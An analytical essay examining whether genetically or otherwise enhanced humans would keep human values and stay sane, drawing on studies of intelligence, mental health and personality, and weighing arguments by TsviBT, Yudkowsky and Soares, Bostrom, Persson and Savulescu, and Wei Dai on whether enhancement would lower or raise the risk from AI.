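Every plan that relies on enhanced people assumes that someone who becomes much smarter will still have human values. If that assumption is wrong, enhancement is another way to create powerful minds with strange aims. Even if it holds, some enhanced people may be cruel or reckless, as some people are now.

### The human starting point

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned" and AI does not. Enhanced people would have essentially the same brain design and emotions as everyone else, and most would grow up in families and go to school with other children. An AI that has learned to talk like a person has no such background. Yudkowsky and Soares think its thinking and motives differ enormously from ours, whereas modestly smarter humans would probably be about as easy to understand as other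 people.

They also point out that the smartest people alive have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. A mathematician with an IQ of 160 can fall in love, worry about ageing parents and envy a colleague. That IQ is 60 points above average, roughly the gain that repeated embryo selection might produce, so a large difference in intelligence does not have to bring a large difference in motives.

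Ordinary human motives are only a modest safeguard, though. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and nearly all scored well above average. *Singularity the hard way*, a forum post in favor of slowly raising all of humanity's intelligence, assumes that the resulting superintelligences would be friendly to humans because they would be human themselves. One reader replied by asking what slave owners would have done with two or three times their intelligence. Another thought that people were friendlier than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but that they could still do terrible things and often did not understand their own goals.

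These replies show that enhanced people might become tyrants, but give much less reason to think they would kill everyone. Even tyrants usually want subjects, and most have friends or children.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that modestly enhanced people would be safer than AI. The enhanced researchers would have to be smart enough to design a safe superintelligence, but they would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. Starting from a human mind is therefore a weaker safeguard in Kurzweil's plan, in which most of a person's mind would eventually be digital.

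### Why small steps matter

Gradual enhancement lets people check each generation before they create a smarter one. If each step adds 15 points, people with an IQ of 160 can assess people with an IQ of 175, just as an experienced teacher can often tell when a slightly cleverer student is bluffing. Someone with an IQ of 100 would find it much harder to judge someone at 205.

TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways society might fail enhanced people who are far outside its experience. Others might struggle to pass on their values to these people, to help them find friends and a useful place in the world, or to notice when they were lying or overconfident. TsviBT set out to collect arguments against enhancement and does not accept all of them, but the risk of such failures is a good reason to avoid large jumps in intelligence.

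Small steps work only if people wait long enough to see the results. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder often appear in early adulthood, and some people behave well until they have power over others. Properly checking each generation might therefore take 40 years.

Values could also drift too slowly for anyone to notice. If each generation kept 95% of its parents' concern for ordinary people, the tenth generation would have about 60% of the original concern. Parents would see no alarming change in their children, and each generation would judge the next by its own altered standards. Unenhanced people could still object, but only if they had kept enough power to be heard.

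### Would an enhanced brain stay sane?

Yudkowsky (2006) was more worried about enhanced people than he is now. He argued that the brain did not evolve to be modified, so its parts work properly only within narrow limits. Just changing the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. He thought the risk of insanity would increase as people moved further from the brain's natural design. He also considered anyone substantially smarter than human a risk to the whole world, because such a person, if malevolent, might build a dangerous AI.

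This argument is strongest against methods that alter an adult brain. Millions of extra connections or a large transplant of neurons would put the brain in a state no brain has ever been in. Embryo selection uses gene variants that living people already carry, and the child's brain grows in the normal way. If the child's intelligence stays within the present human range, researchers can study the mental health of people who are already about as intelligent.

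Yudkowsky also thought that AI had an advantage over the brain. A kind human starts with all the complexity of human morality, but engineers could in principle design an AI to remain stable while it improved itself. They could give it several layers of precautions, cautious ways of making decisions and very large safety margins, none of which the brain got from natural selection.

Today's AI developers train their systems instead of designing them this way, though they can add monitors and filters. Like a brain, a trained network comes from a process that did not make it easy to understand or safe to modify. For now, AI has therefore lost the main safety advantage Yudkowsky saw in it, and it also lacks a brain's human starting point.

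AI still has some smaller advantages. Developers can save a copy of a network before changing it, restore that copy if the change makes the network worse, and test thousands of identical copies. Nobody can restore an earlier version of a person. Engineers may also one day learn to design a stable AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers will.

### Intelligence and mental illness

Geneticists can estimate whether the variants that raise intelligence also raise the risk of mental illness. The result is a genetic correlation from −1 to 1, where a negative figure means that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk. In *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) combined data from 14 groups of people with European ancestry. They found that intelligence had a genetic correlation of −0.36 with attention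 deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), −0.27 with symptoms of depression, −0.21 with schizophrenia and +0.43 with long life.

Autism was an exception, with a correlation of +0.25. According to *Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence*, four earlier studies also found that variants linked to autism are associated with higher intelligence. But all four took their autism data from the same group of about 5,000 cases, so they are weaker evidence than four independent studies would be.

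Studies of people's actual health are also mostly reassuring. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) followed 272,351 Norwegian men who had taken ability tests for military service at about 18. Between the ages of 36 and 40, 30% of the men in the lowest ability group were diagnosed with a mental disorder, compared with 10% in the highest group. Cleverer men also had fewer disorders than their less clever brothers, so family background cannot explain the whole difference. Some of it might still be because cleverer men are less likely to see a doctor.

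*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,137 people in UK Biobank who scored at least 2 SD above the national average with 236,273 people closer to the average. The high scorers felt less isolated and had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They did not have significantly more of any other mental disorder, but schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were too rare in the sample for a reliable comparison.

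An earlier study of members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on IQ tests, found unusually high rates of mental disorders. Williams and colleagues think this sample was misleading. Parents and teachers often have a child tested because they are worried about the child's behaviour, and people who join Mensa may differ from equally intelligent people who do not.

Bipolar disorder is the most doubtful case. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies in which people of high ability were more likely to develop it, though one of them counted anyone with an IQ above 115 as high-ability. Nordmo and colleagues found little connection in either direction. *Splitting schizophrenia* reports a genetic correlation of only −0.07 between bipolar disorder and IQ.

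The side effects of enhancement may also depend on which mental abilities a laboratory selects for. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025) separated the genetics of quick reactions and reasoning about new problems from the genetics of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Variants linked to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were associated with slower reactions and weaker reasoning, but with slightly more knowledge. Selecting embryos by a score based mainly on vocabulary might therefore slightly raise the risk of both disorders, while selecting for reasoning would probably lower it.

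Selecting embryos by today's genetic scores for intelligence seems safe for mental health. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a Herasight study, found that people with higher scores had better mental health on average. This finding is more relevant to embryo selection than a comparison of people by IQ, because a laboratory would choose embryos by their genetic scores.

### Intelligence and character

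A person's mental health is weak evidence of their values. Most people with a mental illness are no danger to others, and a sane person may want to rule the world.

Intelligence is only weakly linked to most personality traits. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, only openness and neuroticism are consistently linked to giftedness. Intelligent people tend to be more open to new ideas, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.33, and slightly less prone to negative emotions. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled data from about 403,000 people and found a correlation of −0.08 between general mental ability and neuroticism.

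Agreeableness, which includes kindness and willingness to cooperate, is the most important of the five traits for safety. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and mental ability among 299 Spanish university students. This would be worrying if it held in the general population, but the sample was small, and university admission may itself create the pattern if less able students need to be more cooperative to get in.

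If intelligence and kindness are largely independent, enhancement would make both kind and unkind people more capable. TsviBT asks what would happen if a three-year-old suddenly had an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, there would be little harm, but otherwise the result would be disastrous. IQ tests do not measure wisdom, so a programme that selects only for IQ might produce people with much more power to change the world but no better judgement about whether to use it.

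Selecting for kindness as well would achieve little with present knowledge. In 2026, Nature Asia reported a large study in which common genetic variants accounted for 7.4% to 10.6% of the variation in each personality trait. Even a perfect score based on those variants would correlate with the trait at only about 0.3. Choosing the best of ten embryos for agreeableness would add about a third of a standard deviation, and parents would have to give up most of the possible gain in IQ. A loving upbringing might have a larger effect, but nobody can guarantee that a child will have one.

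### Beyond the present range

The evidence about mental health mostly stops far below the IQ that supporters of enhancement want to reach. The highest-scoring group began at an IQ of about 126 in the Norwegian study and 130 in UK Biobank, while TsviBT's target is 205.

*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) compared 1,238 people from the top 0.03% with 8,172 ordinary people. It put the first group's average IQ at about 170, though the usual bell curve suggests about 155. The genetic correlation between extreme and ordinary intelligence was 0.86, so mostly the same variants affect both. Twin studies in *Genetics and intelligence differences* also suggest that highly intelligent people have more of the same genetic advantages as others, rather than different ones. This is a good reason to expect someone with an IQ of 155 to have a normal human mind, but these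 studies did not examine anyone's motives.

Small correlations can have large effects when people push a trait far enough. The table covers three conditions, on the assumptions that each affects 1% of people before enhancement, that genes matter as much for each condition as for IQ, and that the correlation stays the same at every level.

| Condition | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Rate after a gain of 5 points | After 50 points | After 105 points |
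|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.21 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Autism | +0.25 | 1.2% | 7% | 28% |

Nobody knows whether these correlations would hold in people with an IQ of 205, so the last column is not a forecast. Autism is not a threat to anyone's safety, and a laboratory could select against the variants involved if parents wanted. The same arithmetic is more worrying for traits that researchers have barely measured. Suppose that the genetic correlation between intelligence and concern for others is −0.05, so weak that people would hardly notice it today. A gain of 105 IQ points would then lower average concern by about a third of an SD, and the proportion of people as callous as today's most callous 1% would rise to about 2.4%.

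The mental health benefits of intelligence might also level off at high IQs. Nordmo and colleagues suggest that less intelligent people may have more mental disorders partly because they have worse jobs and live in poorer neighbourhoods. Raising someone's IQ from 85 to 115 might help them escape these conditions, but raising it from 160 to 205 would not, and it might leave them with nobody who could follow their thoughts.

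There is therefore good evidence that people made slightly smarter by embryo selection would stay sane, and fair evidence that people raised to the top of the current range of human intelligence would too. There is almost no evidence about people beyond that range or adults whose brains have been heavily altered.

### Who gets enhancement first

Even if every enhanced person had normal human values, a small group with a great advantage could dominate everyone else. New medical technologies are usually expensive at first, so the first enhanced children would probably have rich parents. If the price took 25 years to fall, these children would start their careers before most other parents could afford enhancement.

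TsviBT worries that the first enhanced people might form a close community. They would then be likely to make the same mistakes and less likely to correct one another. Both they and other people might trust their judgment too much, in their own case because they had always been the cleverest people in the room. People left behind might feel they no longer had any influence over the future.

If enhancement is controversial, the first parents to use it may also be unusually overconfident or willing to break rules, and they may raise their children to be the same. Public hostility could make matters worse, because enhanced people who are persecuted may stop caring about the rest of society.

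*Singularity the hard way* argues that if enhancement is slow and nearly everyone can get it at about the same time, enhanced people with bad aims will face many equally intelligent people with better ones. This should work against a would-be dictator, who needs to overpower the rest, but it works less well against someone who can cause a global catastrophe alone. If one enhanced person in a hundred would do so given the chance, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes many.

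### Children and states

A programme to produce alignment researchers through genetic enhancement would plan the lives of people who could not agree to take part, because genetic methods work before birth. TsviBT expects some parents and subcultures to enlist enhanced children in their own causes. People who fear AI could do the same, and some have already proposed raising enhanced children to share their concern.

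Children who grow up hearing that the world depends on them may suffer under the pressure and may rebel. The pressure could also make them worse researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can recognise a bad solution, but someone whose family and teachers have waited 25 years for an answer has a strong motive to believe they have found one.

States could apply much more pressure than parents. A government that forces people to use enhancement might also tell the resulting children where to work, including in weapons or AI laboratories. Governments might also want citizens who are easy to control. TsviBT thinks it might be good for people to be able to influence their own traits, such as kindness, but warns that this brings a risk of coercion. For now, genetic scores predict personality only weakly, so a government that tried to breed obedience would not get far with one round of selection.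 Repeated selection with better scores might achieve much more.

### Chosen researchers or open access?

Yudkowsky and Soares think these problems would be manageable under their conditions of visible altruism, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution. They accept that members of any organisation may put their own interests ahead of its purpose, and that this matters much more when the organisation is creating a superintelligence.

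TsviBT starts from the opposite assumption, that anyone may use enhancement. An exclusive programme would be morally doubtful and would give other people a good reason to oppose it. It would probably be impractical too, because clinics already use related technology to reduce the risk of disease, and the public has a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early stages are over. TsviBT does not think an inventor must share a new method with everyone immediately, but wants the case for enhancement to hold even if nobody can restrict it to good people.

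The two approaches conflict if people are chosen for enhancement based on their altruism. That isn't possible with genetic methods, because nobody can observe an embryo's altruism. Yudkowsky and Soares could apply their condition directly only with a method that works on adults. With genetic methods, society would have to give many families access to enhancement and choose the researchers after the children had grown up. This would be compatible with open access and would let enhanced people refuse the job.

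Choosing adults would reduce the risk but not remove it. If 5% of the candidates had bad aims and the institution detected four out of five of them, about 1% of those who passed would still have bad aims, or about one person in a team of 100. Highly intelligent candidates might also be good at pretending to be kind, so the institution would need to limit what any member could do alone. The institution would have no control over the enhanced people it rejected.

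Open access also makes it harder to keep the steps small. Parents who can choose freely may want the largest gain available, and a clinic offering 50 IQ points would attract customers from one offering 15. Governments could keep access equal by setting the same limit for everyone. But a country might be tempted to break the limit to gain an advantage over its rivals, and the other countries might not find out until the children were at school.

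## Whether smarter people would lower or raise the risk from AI

If anyone can use enhancement, some enhanced people will work on making AI safe and others on making it more powerful. Enhancement lowers the risk from AI only if it speeds up safety research and regulation more than it speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

Bostrom argues that people should slow down technologies that could destroy humanity and speed up those that protect it, a rule he calls differential technological development. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, outlines how this rule supports both slowing enhancement, because it is one path to superintelligence, and speeding it up, because smarter people might work out how to control a superintelligence. Deciding between the two requires an estimate of which effect is larger.

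TsviBT wrote *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which gives reasons to think that enhancement would reduce the risk, and then a companion piece, which collects the opposing reasons. In March 2026 TsviBT still thought enhancement was likely to help, but was not sure.

### The reversal test

TsviBT's shortest argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and it is hard to believe that today's level of intelligence happens to be the best one for avoiding extinction. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk. TsviBT adds that this is not really a proof.

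Bostrom and Ord devised the method behind this argument in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to expose an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it and only 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

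Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by reversing the proposal. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise intelligence, and also bad to lower it, has to explain why the current level is best. There can be good explanations. Evolution may have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of making the change may outweigh the benefit, or the change may be too risky. Or people may have no duty to create better lives for those who do not yet exist. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these explanations justifies rejecting safe, affordable enhancement of intelligence.

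However, they were asking whether enhancement would be good overall, while TsviBT is asking about the risk of extinction, mainly from AI. A much less intelligent humanity could not build a superintelligence. If people are on the rising side of Dai's inverted U, making everyone slightly less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, at least for a while. Someone who believes this rejects TsviBT's first step and has no coincidence to explain. They can still oppose making people less intelligent, because it would also make them worse at medicine, government and nearly everything else.

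Another of Bostrom and Ord's thought experiments has the same limitation. A poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and people become smarter than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to put the poison back. Similarly, nobody who fears AI wants to put lead back into petrol to make computer scientists less able. These examples are good evidence that people value intelligence, but not that it makes AI safer.

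Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. The test is therefore a better argument for a gain of 5 IQ points than for TsviBT's target of 205. Clarke (2020) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test, and also disputes their account of the burden of proof.

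TsviBT's companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, gives a direct reply to the test, which is that today's level of intelligence may be the best one for now because laws and institutions have adapted to it. If people suddenly became much smarter, the agencies that regulate dangerous technology might not keep up. This is a reason to enhance people slowly, so that institutions have time to adapt, but not a reason to avoid enhancement altogether.

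### Is it easier to do harm than good?

TsviBT's more substantial argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear fuel melt down is much easier than getting useful energy from it. Similarly, developers need less understanding to build a dangerous AI than a safe one. If safety is short of ideas, and smarter people have more ideas, enhancement should help safety more than it helps developers build dangerous AI.

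The amount of feedback also differs. Developers can build a hundred weak AIs that don't work and learn from each, but they may get only one attempt at a safe superintelligence. TsviBT expects extra intelligence to be especially valuable for that attempt, because people would have to find their mistakes by thinking instead of by experiment.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also believe that harm is easier than good, but see this as a reason to worry about enhancement. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) points out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, while few ever get a chance to save that many. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, whereas English settlers spread the disease with infected blankets.

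Persson and Savulescu expect science to give perhaps millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth, and they include AI among the possible means. If one person in 100 million wanted to do this, there would be 80 such people, and the world would be safe only as long as they lacked the means. Smarter people would make science advance faster, so the means would spread sooner. Persson and Savulescu therefore think faster progress is in one respect a change for the worse until people also become morally better.

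TsviBT is thinking of developers who don't want a catastrophe but might cause one by mistake, which greater intelligence would help them avoid. Persson and Savulescu are thinking of people who want to cause a catastrophe and would be more likely to succeed if they were smarter. TsviBT notes that even most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so the main danger from AI seems to be error and competition rather than malice. Persson and Savulescu's argument is therefore more convincing about engineered viruses than about AI, though a powerful AI could also help someone design a virus.

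TsviBT's argument has a gap too. Even if safe AI takes more ideas than unsafe AI, enhanced people could find the last idea needed for unsafe AI before they find all the ideas needed for safe AI. The argument is strongest if people can already build a dangerous AI, because extra intelligence then adds little danger. If AI developers still lack a basic idea, enhanced people might find it.

### Making people kinder as well

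Persson and Savulescu want scientists to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In an earlier paper, they wrote that safe and effective treatments of this kind should be compulsory.

The philosopher John Harris disagrees with Persson and Savulescu on almost every point. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he denies that harm is easier than help. His example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and probably saved everyone on board within minutes. Persson and Savulescu reply, more convincingly, that Schuringa could do this only because someone else had put those people in danger, and that such opportunities are very rare.

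Harris is more persuasive when he argues that moral improvement consists largely of better thinking. Racial prejudice usually involves false beliefs, and education has done a lot to reduce it. He also doubts that any treatment could remove harmful aversions and leave useful ones alone, such as people's aversion to torturers. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of enhancement, because thinking well depends on certain moral qualities. Someone too proud to admit a mistake, for example, will learn less from it.

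If they are right, greater intelligence should bring some moral improvement. But there have been enough clever and cruel people in history to show that it does not automatically bring much.

Harris also accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to pause cognitive enhancement until scientists have perfected moral enhancement. They deny this, since smarter scientists might be needed to find moral treatments in time, and ask why people can't have both. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise warn that putting moral enhancement first would hold back both kinds.

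A critic in *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, 2014) argues that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu think, the officials who design the treatment will be deficient too, and may build their own faults into it.

In reply to TsviBT, Riccardo Zucco suggested that a charity could pay for the cognitive enhancement of people who volunteered for a treatment that also made them more compassionate. Zucco admits that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. The proposal isn't feasible at present, since no known treatment reliably improves character and genetic scores barely predict it.

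### Which research would gain most?

*HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes between making AI more powerful by applying proven ideas in enormous training runs and doing so by finding new ideas. Smarter people would help more with the search for new ideas, because it lacks good ones. That search is also much harder to regulate, since a person can do it with an ordinary computer and a notebook. Large training runs depend more on chips and money, but the money attracts clever people. TsviBT does not endorse all these arguments as written, but was given real pause by some.

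Safety research also needs new ideas, but it may be harder to divide among many people. AI developers can see what their current system does badly, try many changes at once, and combine the ones that work. Safety researchers can run fewer useful experiments, because some of the most important problems may appear only in AIs that do not exist yet. Their discoveries often show that a whole class of solutions will fail. A newcomer who does not understand most of these results will probably waste time on an approach that cannot work.

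The table shows why this matters in a hypothetical case where dangerous AI is 20 years away and alignment is 30 years away. In this case, researchers can divide 90% of the work on AI among themselves, but only half of the work on alignment. The rest must be done one step at a time, however many people work on it.

| Change in the researchers | Years to dangerous AI | Years to alignment |
|---|---|---|
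| No change | 20 | 30 |
| Ten times as many, no smarter | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Same number, three times as fast at everything | 6.7 | 10 |
| Same number, three times as fast at AI and six times as fast at alignment | 6.7 | 5 |

Adding more people of the same ability raises the risk from AI. Making researchers smarter would lead to alignment being solved before advanced AI is built only if it sped up alignment research considerably more than AI development.

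Smarter people might lower the risk if alignment depends on a few very difficult insights. The companion piece suggests that AI safety benefits mainly from more people who are extremely intelligent, while AI development also benefits from more people who are only fairly intelligent. This favours strong enhancement over weak enhancement. Embryo selection gives only small gains, which may be the least helpful for reducing the risk from AI. But it produces very few exceptional people, so it is unlikely to do much harm either.

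The assumption about splitting up the work may also become outdated. AI systems already do some AI research, and developers can run many copies of them at once. If those copies do most of the work that can be divided, an extra thousand clever engineers will matter less to AI development than they would today.

### Would a richer society want AI less?

TsviBT argues that the wealth enhanced people create would make society wiser, as well as weaken the motive to gamble on AI. Over the past few centuries, people have become richer, healthier and freer, and have fought fewer wars. A society with money and time to spare can think further ahead and pay more people to watch AI developers.

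TsviBT suspects that some clever children are drawn to building AI because they are lonely. A child who is bullied at school and has no intellectual equals may grow up wanting an ambitious project that doesn't require other people's cooperation or permission. If there were many more children of similar ability, such a child might prefer doing science with friends to building an artificial scientist. TsviBT calls this speculative and does not know whether it applies to 4% of such children or 40%.

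It looks doubtful so far that wealth lowers the risk from AI. The richest country is home to several of the leading AI companies, and its wealth pays for their chips. A large supply of geniuses wouldn't remove the commercial motive for AI either. If a company could hire an enhanced engineer for $500,000 a year or get the same work from an AI for $5,000, it would want the AI. Governments and companies also want AI for an advantage over their rivals, who would have enhanced employees too.

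Enhancement might even speed up AI development. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that today's developers might try to finish before smarter people replace or stop them. A government might also rush its AI programme if a rival country had a secret enhancement programme. The number of people working on large AI models has grown quickly even though warnings about AI are now common. Enhanced children who grow up hearing the same warnings and seeing the same salaries may also choose to work on AI.

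### Faster research and slow politics

Smarter people could speed up research without speeding up politics. Before governments can regulate AI, campaigners have to explain the danger to voters and politicians, who need time to take it in and are busy with other problems. Then governments have to negotiate. According to the companion piece, this work takes patience and legwork more than brilliant ideas. With genetic methods, nearly all the voters and politicians would also have been born too early to benefit.

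For example, suppose that dangerous AI is 20 years away and that a treaty to stop it will take 15. If enhanced researchers double the speed of AI research, dangerous AI will arrive in 10 years, but the treaty may still take 15. Over time, AI researchers could also get so far ahead of regulators that the regulators lose control altogether, as governments partly did with online piracy.

TsviBT gives two replies in the first essay. First, if everyone can use enhancement, it also strengthens the majority who do not want anyone to build dangerous AI, and majorities usually restrain reckless minorities. Second, if society now steers many of its cleverest people towards dangerous work, that is a separate hard problem, which smarter people might help to solve. TsviBT also doubts the sincerity of critics who think that society turns intelligence to bad ends but do not spend their time finding out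 why.

The charge of insincerity is unfair, since someone can notice a problem without being the right person to fix it. The argument about majorities is stronger, but it depends on timing, because an enhanced majority would take decades to grow up, while a few enhanced researchers could affect AI as soon as they started work.

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered how enhancement would affect the whole economy. He expected any powerful form of it to spread widely and speed up scientific and economic growth. He regretfully leaned towards the view that a slower-growing world had a better chance of building safe AI.

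Safety researchers could avoid this effect by keeping enhancement to themselves, but Muehlhauser thought the secret would be very hard to keep. He imagined one exception, a powerful method that also gave users a 10% chance of cancer. A few people devoted to safety might accept that risk, but most AI developers would not.

Faster growth can also reduce danger, because some catastrophes could happen in any year. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war is 0.1% a year, reaching a safe superintelligence 20 years sooner avoids about two percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile only if having 20 fewer years to prepare raises the chance of an AI disaster by less than two points. People who think AI is by far the greatest danger will therefore usually prefer the extra years.

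### Is intelligence what people lack?

Muehlhauser also doubted that intelligence was the main thing missing. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out how to build a safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and were not racing against unsafe AI. If they failed, he wrote, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140.

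He based this partly on people he knew. Some were highly intelligent but would have welcomed an AI that maximised a mathematical measure of complexity on which random noise scores very well. A few acquaintances are weak evidence about intelligent people in general, but more recent events have raised the same doubt on a much larger scale.

In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai doubted that smarter people would lower the risk. Dai estimated that about 11 million people in the world had IQs above 145, and observed that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now. Dai gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago, these people might never have thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. Dai concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, seems to depend surprisingly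 little on intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little about humanity's most serious weakness, and could make things worse by creating more and harder strategic problems.

Dai also cited as evidence how long it took anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments, and how late people were to properly debate whether to enhance humans or build AI first. Another participant objected that the figure of 11 million was too high because it assumed a worldwide average IQ of 100. Dai's later estimates imply about 6 or 7 million, which hardly affects the argument.

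Dai's observation shows that intelligence is not enough to make people act on the risk from AI, but it does not show that intelligence is unrelated to whether they do. If one in 10,000 of these very intelligent people worked on the problem, that would be only about 700 people, and Dai could still say "almost none". But if only one in a million other people worked on it, very intelligent people would be a hundred times as likely to do so. Testing Dai's conclusion would require comparing these rates and finding out how many very intelligent people work on making AI more powerful.

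Clever people might also not act for other reasons. Some have considered the arguments and disagree. Others think the danger is real but believe they could do nothing useful about it, or would rather do mathematics. Not all of these reasons are failures of judgement, though the result for AI safety is the same. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern is spreading among technically able people, but they signed it while their companies were building more powerful AI.

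TsviBT's tentative answer was that strategic competence belongs with other rare abilities that humanity needs, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very unlike oneself, and organising large groups. Each requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has yet identified. Someone who has those traits can still achieve much more with a higher IQ. Intelligence can also make up for missing traits, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to build on. For instance, someone without natural empathy can understand others by being very smart and working very hard at it.

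Suppose that good strategists need both an IQ of at least 160 and the unknown traits, which one person in 1,000 has regardless of IQ. About 250,000 people have an IQ that high, so about 250 would make good strategists. If enhancement produced ten times as many people at that level, there would be about 2,500 good strategists. So enhancement could greatly increase the supply of good strategists even if strategic competence were rare among clever people.

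However, the number of very intelligent people without the traits would also grow, from about 250,000 to about 2.5 million, and many of them could work on AI. TsviBT's answer is a good reason to expect more strategists, but their proportion would stay the same. The increase would reduce the risk from AI only if a few thousand good strategists can achieve something that a few hundred cannot, such as persuading governments to halt AI or solving alignment themselves.

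TsviBT also wants to improve the other traits through good parenting, a healthy intellectual culture, and possibly genetics. One reader wished for a wisdom test like the IQ test, since nobody could select embryos for wisdom without one. The reader thought wisdom might be easier to teach than intelligence. If so, teaching it to adults now would be quicker than any genetic method. However, Muehlhauser did not know whether training could take people much beyond the highest level that rationality enthusiasts had already reached.

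### Achievement, bias and cooperation

The best evidence on what very able people go on to do comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes how researchers began the study in 1971 and planned to follow more than 5,000 talented people in five groups for 50 years. They found four of the groups by giving children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, an American university admissions test designed for much older students. They used it because ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish among the ablest children. The fifth group consisted of outstanding graduate students in science and engineering.

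Gifted students earn doctorates, patents and permanent university posts at two to eight times the rate of the general population, according to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*. More ability goes with more achievement even within the top 1%, and researchers have not found a point where the benefit stops. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a rate of doctorates 50 times the usual one, probably because that figure reflects a far more selective group, roughly the top 1 in 10,000, or an IQ of about 156.

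These results make it hard to argue that extra intelligence is useless above some modest level, but they don't show that it is safe. A patent for a faster AI chip counts as much as one for a vaccine, and the researchers did not record whether people's work made the world more or less dangerous. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the measles vaccine. If so few people can do so much good, a similar number might do comparable harm. The studies also include almost nobody near TsviBT's target of 205.

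TsviBT hopes that smarter AI developers would recognise the danger for themselves. Someone who understands viruses will recoil from a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive person, even though the virus is invisible, and a sufficiently intelligent developer might similarly feel the danger of a superintelligence as real and close. TsviBT also thinks that today's developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously smarter and knew more about AI than they did.

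Research on bias only partly supports this hope. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak write in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that more intelligent people were generally less prone to almost every bias they examined in their early work. The most relevant exception is myside bias, the habit of judging arguments by whether they support what one already believes. In experiments that ask people to list arguments for and against their own position on a public issue, they usually list more arguments for it, and people who score high on measures of open-minded thinking do this about as much as everyone else.

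Two later studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* compared myside bias with 15 measures of how people differ and found no reliable link with any of them. One of these measures was cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. More intelligent people tend to score higher on it. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* notes that other results on analytic thinking and myside bias are contradictory.

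AI developers are particularly exposed to myside bias, because their careers and fortunes depend on the belief that their work is acceptable. Smarter developers might be better at spotting a technical error but no more willing to conclude that they should stop. The experiments mostly involve ordinary volunteers, so someone with an IQ of 205 might be different. But researchers have found no clear improvement within the present range of intelligence, so it would be unwise to rely on one above it.

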